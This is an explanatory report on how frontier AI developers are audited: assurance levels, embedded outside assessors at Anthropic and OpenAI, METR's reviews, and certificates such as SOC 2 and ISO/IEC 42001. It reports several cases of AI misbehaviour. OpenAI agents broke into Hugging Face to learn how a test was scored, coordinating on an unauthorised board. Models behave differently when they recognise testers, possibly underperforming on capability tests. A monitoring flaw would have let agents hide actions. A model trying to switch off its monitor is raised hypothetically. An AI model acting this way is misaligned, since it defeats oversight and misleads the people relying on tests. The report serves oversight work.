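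A reviewer can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, either pass or fail or with a middle grade for partial compliance. This method is inexpensive and its results are easy to read, but vague promises produce debatable grades. Alternatively, the company can translate each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures, and the reviewer can test a random set of them. In one mock example, the objective is to keep the safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The five controls include two designated monitors, an escalation procedure and a quarterly review of threats, and the reviewer marks each control yes or no. Controls are easier to check than objectives, but a company could have all five in place and still have an inaccurate safety case. Homewood and colleagues also consider grading processes on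 a five-step maturity scale, but conclude that this is probably more than a compliance review needs.

The company largely decides who hears about the findings. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents. The company announces that a review took place but can keep the result private, and no release has to wait for the outcome. They think this version is feasible for a leading developer's first review, but a customer such as a hospital would learn almost nothing from it. In the "more ambitious" version, the reviewer also sees internal procedures and interviews staff every year. The company publishes the overall result, gives large customers a confidential summary, and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The "comprehensive" version adds technical evidence and a public summary. Boards and senior managers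 would generally get a detailed report.

Homewood and colleagues argue that reviews are likely to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. Their evidence comes from other settings and includes research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect at AI companies, but those studies can't show how large it would be.

Third-party reviews have drawbacks. Reviewers who see security systems and model details become a new target for thieves. By one count, third parties of all kinds, not only reviewers, caused 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take up managers' and lawyers' time, and some of the cost is the same whatever the scope, so small developers may be unable to afford one. A mistaken result creates false confidence if the developer passes and undeserved bad publicity if it fails.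 Staff may also behave better around a scheduled review than at other times. Tying reviews to model releases would use this tendency to encourage good behavior around releases, but it could delay them, so companies are likely to resist.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the readiness dates for the upper levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

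| Level | Typical duration | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

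At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off. The auditor also reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key people. These checks can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the audit may miss intentional concealment, and a developer that filled in its release checklist a week after the launch would probably pass.

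An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor sees part of the system's inner workings, reads samples of training logs and decision records, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use. A backdated checklist would be much harder to get past this auditor. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so a secret training run or a system the company left off its list of systems could escape notice.

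AAL-3 removes most of those ways to hide information from auditors. Auditors have full access to every model, can examine any area of concern, and follow major decisions as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, which should expose a large undeclared training run. The audit still requires trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company could defeat it by compromising the monitoring or colluding with several other parties.

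At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is well-resourced and will use any opportunity to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms control treaties, and think agreements between the United States and China may one day need it. Even at this level, a company could cheat by a method nobody had foreseen, or by exploiting an undiscovered flaw in the cryptography that protects the logs.

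"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. The two recommended levels are therefore useful mainly against error and carelessness, and would give only limited assurance to a hospital that suspects a developer of lying.

An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a high level doesn't mean the company is safe. The levels also don't come with false-pass rates, so the hospital has no number for "AAL-2" to use in Bayes' rule. It can only infer that the false-pass rate should fall as the level rises.

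Accountants have long used a similar scale with two grades. For limited assurance, an accountant makes inquiries and checks whether the figures look plausible, then reports finding nothing to suggest that they are wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the figures are right in all material respects.

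AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in name and form, with a sample conclusion that begins "we found no evidence". Some standards in other fields wouldn't count it as an audit. AAL-2's sample conclusion is positive, as in reasonable assurance: the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes there is no active deception, while an accountant giving reasonable assurance on a set of accounts has to consider material fraud as well as honest mistakes. Reasonable assurance therefore seems to fall somewhere between AAL-2 and AAL-3, and a buyer who treats "moderate assurance" as equivalent to a clean financial audit would be expecting too much.

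The accountants' grades also rest on detailed standards, which the AALs lack. Brundage co-founded the non-profit AVERI to promote these audits, and his post *The Launch of AVERI* says the proposal "provides only a vision". He calls AEF-1, a first standard for outside evaluations, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that auditors can act on.

### The developers' narrower view

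The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of the companies that would face these audits, describes a smaller role for outsiders. Its report covers assessments of models and their safeguards, but not general auditing or regulatory compliance. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own work by repeating tests or reviewing methods and reasoning. They can test a model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also provide expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

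On the deployment claim, such assessors could say a good deal about whether a model is above the threshold and whether its filters work, but they would not necessarily find out whether the company switched the filters on before giving a partner access. When outsiders only lend expertise, they may never judge the developer's claims, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the outside experts a developer lists approved the model.

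The Frontier Model Forum is cautious because internal teams know their systems best and few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Without technical standards, results from different assessors are also hard to compare. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, to protect assets such as training data and model weights. It also concedes that each method has limits. Repeating a test is expensive, and a model may give different answers each time. Document reviews show how the company meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress. Even expert attackers may miss an attack that somebody discovers after release.

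These constraints are real, and Homewood and colleagues share the worry about security. But minimum access suits narrow questions better than broad ones. An assessor who sees only what a particular test requires can't rule out an undisclosed model elsewhere in the company. The two sides also disagree about relying on the developer's own staff. The Forum's report says that sufficiently independent employees can take part in some open-ended assessments, whereas Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own.

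### Following the framework and being safe

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. The two reviews can reach different conclusions. Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 broke its policy but, in its own judgement, posed minimal risk. A company that set a threshold far too high could release a dangerous model while fully complying with its framework.

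If an audit only reviews compliance, developers can also pass more easily by promising little or by promising it vaguely. Most companies' frameworks scored poorly in the 2025 comparison, so many developers could pass a compliance review without having promised much. An adequacy review would address this, but it needs a standard other than the company's own. Brundage and colleagues include both kinds of judgement in their definition of an audit, and acknowledge that nobody has yet produced universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI.

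A buyer should check whether an assessor judged risk or compliance. METR judged risk when it agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-2026 models were low. The yearly procedural review that Anthropic promises is about compliance.

### Tests that lag behind the models

Both kinds of review depend on tests of what a model can do, and researchers warned in 2026 that these tests were falling behind. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

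In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models also respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. When the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, which alerted testers. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this recognition was no longer visible in newer models, and that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

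This could undermine the deployment claim without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a model would score 55% on the biological weapons test under ordinary conditions but scores 45% because it responds differently to testers. The company's threshold is 50%, so it releases the model without the extra filters. Every log and approval is in order, and the assessor who repeats the test also gets 45%. The audit correctly finds that the company followed its procedure, even though the model would exceed the threshold under ordinary conditions. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to look for deliberate underperformance from AAL-2 upwards, but Steinhardt's remark suggests that auditors can't yet count on finding it.

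Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when the model has no sign that it is being tested. Steinhardt doubts that human review of randomly chosen interactions is enough, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and that a role without one can't be audited.

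## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

An assessor who works from documents sees only what the developer sends. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving small teams of outside researchers desks, company laptops and access to some internal systems. The companies call these researchers embedded evaluators or embedded assessors. They can follow a question from one record to the next and ask the staff involved about it, which should make it harder for a developer to pass an assessment it should fail. How much harder depends on the terms of the arrangement, which differ considerably between the two companies and even between assessors at the same company.

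### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's report of 26 August described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

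According to Mother Jones, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit carried out the investigation. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. If the three had tried to read all the messages and files on site in eight-hour days, each would have had about seven seconds per item. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", and that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together.

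The investigators could count messages mechanically, but deciding which agents joined the attack and what it was for took judgement, and they relied for much of that on software they didn't fully trust. Their finding about the attack's purpose is therefore weaker than their message count. The investigation also covered only one incident. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that this incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

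A narrower assessment at OpenAI that summer gave clearer results. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and OpenAI's devices never left the building.

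OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The company told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but they had not checked. A customer such as the hospital therefore has outside evidence that the monitoring had weaknesses in July, but has to trust OpenAI that they are fixed.

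### What METR asked for

On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The negotiations that followed were difficult. A Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information that companies want to protect as trade secrets can also be essential evidence about risk.

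METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. It also proposed a method for assessing the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. As Mother Jones reports, researchers studying unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee working on similar questions. METR also asked to analyse companies' internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

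A rule about redactions is central to METR's approach. The company may remove confidential material, but METR may say that the company did so and whether its own findings depended significantly on what was removed. The July pilot at OpenAI had no such rule. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a report had little in it to begin with or the company removed most of it.

The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

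### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October and is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

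METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' retelling of a TechCrunch article, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices.

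Reports differ on whether METR is barred from seeing some information or only from publishing it. CNA says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists customer data, privileged information and some details of architecture as grounds for redaction, as does UA.News. The difference matters if the hospital wants to know whether Anthropic handles patient records properly, because an assessor could report a conclusion without publishing customer data, but could not reach one without seeing it.

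SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get teams of examiners who follow processes established over decades. He expects METR's staff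 to use most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Krell is probably right that six people can't cover everything, but they can choose where to look, so it would help a buyer to know which parts of the company they left out.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

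Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. As quoted by Mowshowitz, it will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests and attacks do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

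These are unusually clear claims for this field. The one about internal use could be disproved by a single log entry.

METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample copies of the model saved during the run, transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this arrangement is narrower than METR's October proposal. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on the test's scope.

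Transluce, a non-profit, will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. The two organisations intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

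Goodfire studies models' internal computations. It will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the hospital shouldn't count Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion on whether they are safe.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
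|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims examined | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert OpenAI's intentions, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No fixed claim; monitors training and corrects faults |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
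| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks | Not reported |
| Choice of interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves them in advance | Not reported | OpenAI approves them in advance | Not reported |
| Publication rights | No company veto | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | Can publish after redaction | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Can publish after redaction |
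| Permitted redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

### What the restrictions do to a conclusion

If METR reported next spring that it found no serious misbehaviour in the training run at OpenAI, the hospital would learn something about the models from that run but little about any others. It still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. All four could go well even if the company broke a promise to keep certain safeguards on. METR could look into whether Anthropic kept such a promise, because their agreement covers the company's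 practices.

Interview rules affect what an assessor can find. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to raise it on those terms. Brundage and colleagues would expect an auditor to interview staff in several departments even for moderate assurance. If OpenAI picks the interviewees, the hospital learns very little from an assessor's report that none of them raised concerns.

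Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a model tried to switch off its monitor. Apollo can report this if the logs show the attempt, but needs OpenAI's confirmation if the logs are gone. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

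This rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But it also lets the company block evidence that only people can supply, such as why a manager approved a release. The hospital should check Apollo's reports for the number of times OpenAI refused to confirm what an employee said. A refusal doesn't prove that the employee was right, since OpenAI might be protecting a secret, but several refusals on one subject would be a reason to ask OpenAI about it before signing.

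A redaction does less harm if it removes only evidence and leaves the conclusion. The hospital can still act on the conclusion, but it has to trust the assessor's judgement, and other experts can't check the reasoning. Transluce can say publicly whether redactions significantly affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers can draw their own inferences.

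Transluce's agreement also stops it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters little to the hospital when it is deciding about a model already on sale. It matters more if the hospital wants to know about next year's upgrade, or about accidents inside the company. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and the agents could cause harm without any customer using them.

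Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over OpenAI and is an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The hospital can't read the full report, but it can ask OpenAI whether the committee required any changes.

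OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen outsiders before giving them access to its models. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a researcher with a record of unfavorable findings, and customers would find it hard to tell.

The most serious restriction is a veto over publication, like the one Anthropic holds over its lowest tier, though the veto is somewhat weaker when the public knows about the review. Anthropic has said that SecureBio is reviewing the weapons chapter. If no review ever appears, buyers can take the silence as a bad sign, much as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabeled box, but they can't be sure whether the cause is a bad finding, a dispute over secrets or a missed deadline.

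### Altman's pledge and the November terms

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it.

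OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

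The lack of standards explains why terms vary, but it did not stop Anthropic from giving METR broader access a month earlier. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the programme and calls the assessors credible. The programme may be a first step, as OpenAI says, and the planned follow-up with Transluce will be an early sign of whether it is.

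The dispute is sharper because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers. Mowshowitz writes that all three were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not judge whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations investigating the incident. He now calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left.

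The former employees are in a dispute with the company, so they are not neutral, but they saw the negotiations from inside. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors. Assessors would then be less likely to hear about problems that nobody wrote down.

Neither company's new arrangement has produced much yet. Transluce's pilot does not start until December, and as of 23 November METR's Updates page listed no report from its embedded team at Anthropic or from the new programme at OpenAI. The reviews METR carried out at Anthropic under earlier terms are the best guide to what such work can produce.

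### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (2025) published its first review of this kind in October 2025, on a pilot report about the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Besides the public test results, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let METR (2026) read the full text and judge the redactions, so readers of the public version had the opinion of a reviewer who had seen the redacted material.

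In May 2026, METR reviewed an argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field since its release persuaded it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, still found the argument insufficient.

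A hospital that had read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons. That may do no harm once, but a company that argues this way will eventually be wrong. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed it up well before then. This criticism proved important.

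METR investigated that possibility for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic gave it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The results came out on 5 November. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it. Human researchers were still in control of the work.

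Some weaker evidence came from informal polls and interviews, in which staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR had warned in May that people answer such questions unreliably.

Outsiders would have struggled to detect the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out. This is a strong argument for letting assessors inside. It also shows the drawback of Transluce's terms at OpenAI, since a ban on publishing results about internal-only models would have prevented METR from releasing the scores its finding depends on.

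METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

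Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. This is a better reason for secrecy than most, but it would also apply to almost any strong evidence about what makes AI research faster, so the public can expect similar redactions in future reports on the subject.

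Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, argued in September that the science of whether people could lose control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to "verify" safety claims (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. Until they do, she thinks, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine.

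The hospital can't join that argument, but it can look at how an assessor has behaved. An assessor that has published unwelcome findings about a company deserves more trust when it publishes a favorable one. METR has twice published findings that Anthropic presumably didn't welcome. The first was about the February report's reasoning, and the second was that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's warning threshold.

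The terms of a review also affect how far readers can rely on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they still call the review "relatively lightweight". It came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access, so a customer who saw only the two organisations' names and the date could easily have assumed that it was the first result of that access.

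## Certificates and attestation reports that buyers receive

A hospital that asks a developer for proof of its safety practices is more likely to receive a certificate or attestation report than a review like METR's, which it will seldom get. It might receive a SOC 2 report on the controls around a service, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how a company manages its AI work, or an AIUC-1 certificate for a particular AI agent. These documents give the hospital information but do not entitle it to payment.

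Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, holds all three. Among frontier developers, Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. OpenAI has had SOC 2 reports on its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models, and on the business versions of ChatGPT. A report on the business versions doesn't necessarily cover a nurse's personal account.

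### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an attestation report, in which an accountant signs an opinion on a company's description of its controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, writes the rules. No certification body is involved and the accountant issues no certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

The company first describes the system it wants examined, including the service, the software and the people who run it, and then chooses the criteria. These cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). A company needs to pick only one, according to Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011), though nearly all include security. Managers sign a statement that the description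 is fair and that the controls meet the criteria, and the accountant tests whether that statement is true.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a developer has a rule that departing employees must lose access within a day. For Type 1, the accountant checks that the rule exists and would achieve its purpose if followed. For Type 2, the accountant might also pick 25 people who left during the period and look up when each one lost access.

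If two of the 25 kept their access for a week, the accountant lists this as an exception. The opinion can still be clean ("unqualified") if another control made up for the lapse, such as a weekly check that caught both accounts. A qualified opinion means that the controls fell short in a specific respect, and an adverse opinion means that the failures were serious and widespread. An accountant who couldn't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. A hospital that reads only the opinion would miss the two late removals, which appear in a Type 2 report with the accountant's tests and their results, the third ingredient of a SOC 2 report in Journal of Accountancy's list.

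In a SOC 2 report, "processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. An accountant can test that without judging whether a language model's medical answers are true, though a hospital may take the term to mean a check on wrong drug doses. The accounting firm Sensiba writes in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not designed to validate AI accuracy or the oversight of models. Sensiba sells another kind of report to fill this gap, but its description of SOC 2 is fair.

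The AICPA wants to close part of this gap. The current criteria date from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft that adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and related matters. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt it sooner. Points of focus help people apply the criteria, but under the existing rules a company can meet a criterion without addressing every one. A SOC 2 report from 2028 will probably contain more about AI than one from 2026, but a hospital will still have to check which AI controls the accountant tested.

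Companies may share a SOC 2 report with customers, regulators and suppliers, but CPA Practice Advisor (2017) notes that the rules restrict wider use. A hospital buying from an AI developer can normally get the full report by signing a confidentiality agreement. It should ask for the report, because the logo on the developer's website doesn't show which criteria the developer chose or what the accountant found.

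### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. A company that follows it has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide what to do about them, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. The standard also lists controls, and the company records in a statement of applicability which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

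A certification body audits the company in two stages. In the first, auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the system. For example, they might pick three AI products and ask for each one's risk assessment. If one assessment were missing, that could be a minor nonconformity, which the company must plan to correct. If the company had never assessed any product, that would be a major nonconformity, which it would have to fix before receiving a certificate.

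The certificate lasts three years. Auditors check part of the system in a surveillance visit at least once a year and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. A developer certified in March 2026 would expect visits in 2027 and 2028 and a renewal audit by March 2029. A hospital that receives the certificate in late 2027 should ask whether the first visit took place and what the auditors found, since the certificate is usually a page or two long and lists no findings.

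In most countries, a national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, checks the certifiers by examining their procedures and watching their auditors at work. Certifiers of all kinds of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which among other things forbids them from consulting on the systems they certify. In July 2025, ISO added a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for certifiers of AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Certifiers apply it to their own work, and accreditation bodies use it to assess them. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) notes that the market for certifying AI management systems is new and that the standard addresses what certifiers' staff need to know.

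Anthropic received its certificate six months before the final text of ISO/IEC 42006 was published. The timing doesn't make the certificate unsound, but a buyer comparing certificates should ask whether the certifier's accreditation now includes the new standard. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited body, and it may look much like an accredited one. A buyer can tell them apart by looking for the accreditation body's mark and then searching that body's register for the certifier.

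An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines whether an organisation has a working method for dealing with AI risks. The audit does not test a model, and even perfect accreditation would not change that. The organisation largely decides how much risk it will accept, so two developers could hold the same certificate with very different limits on what they will release.

### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 standard deals more directly with how AI behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work with the standard, more than 60 corporate security leaders helped develop it, and it covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

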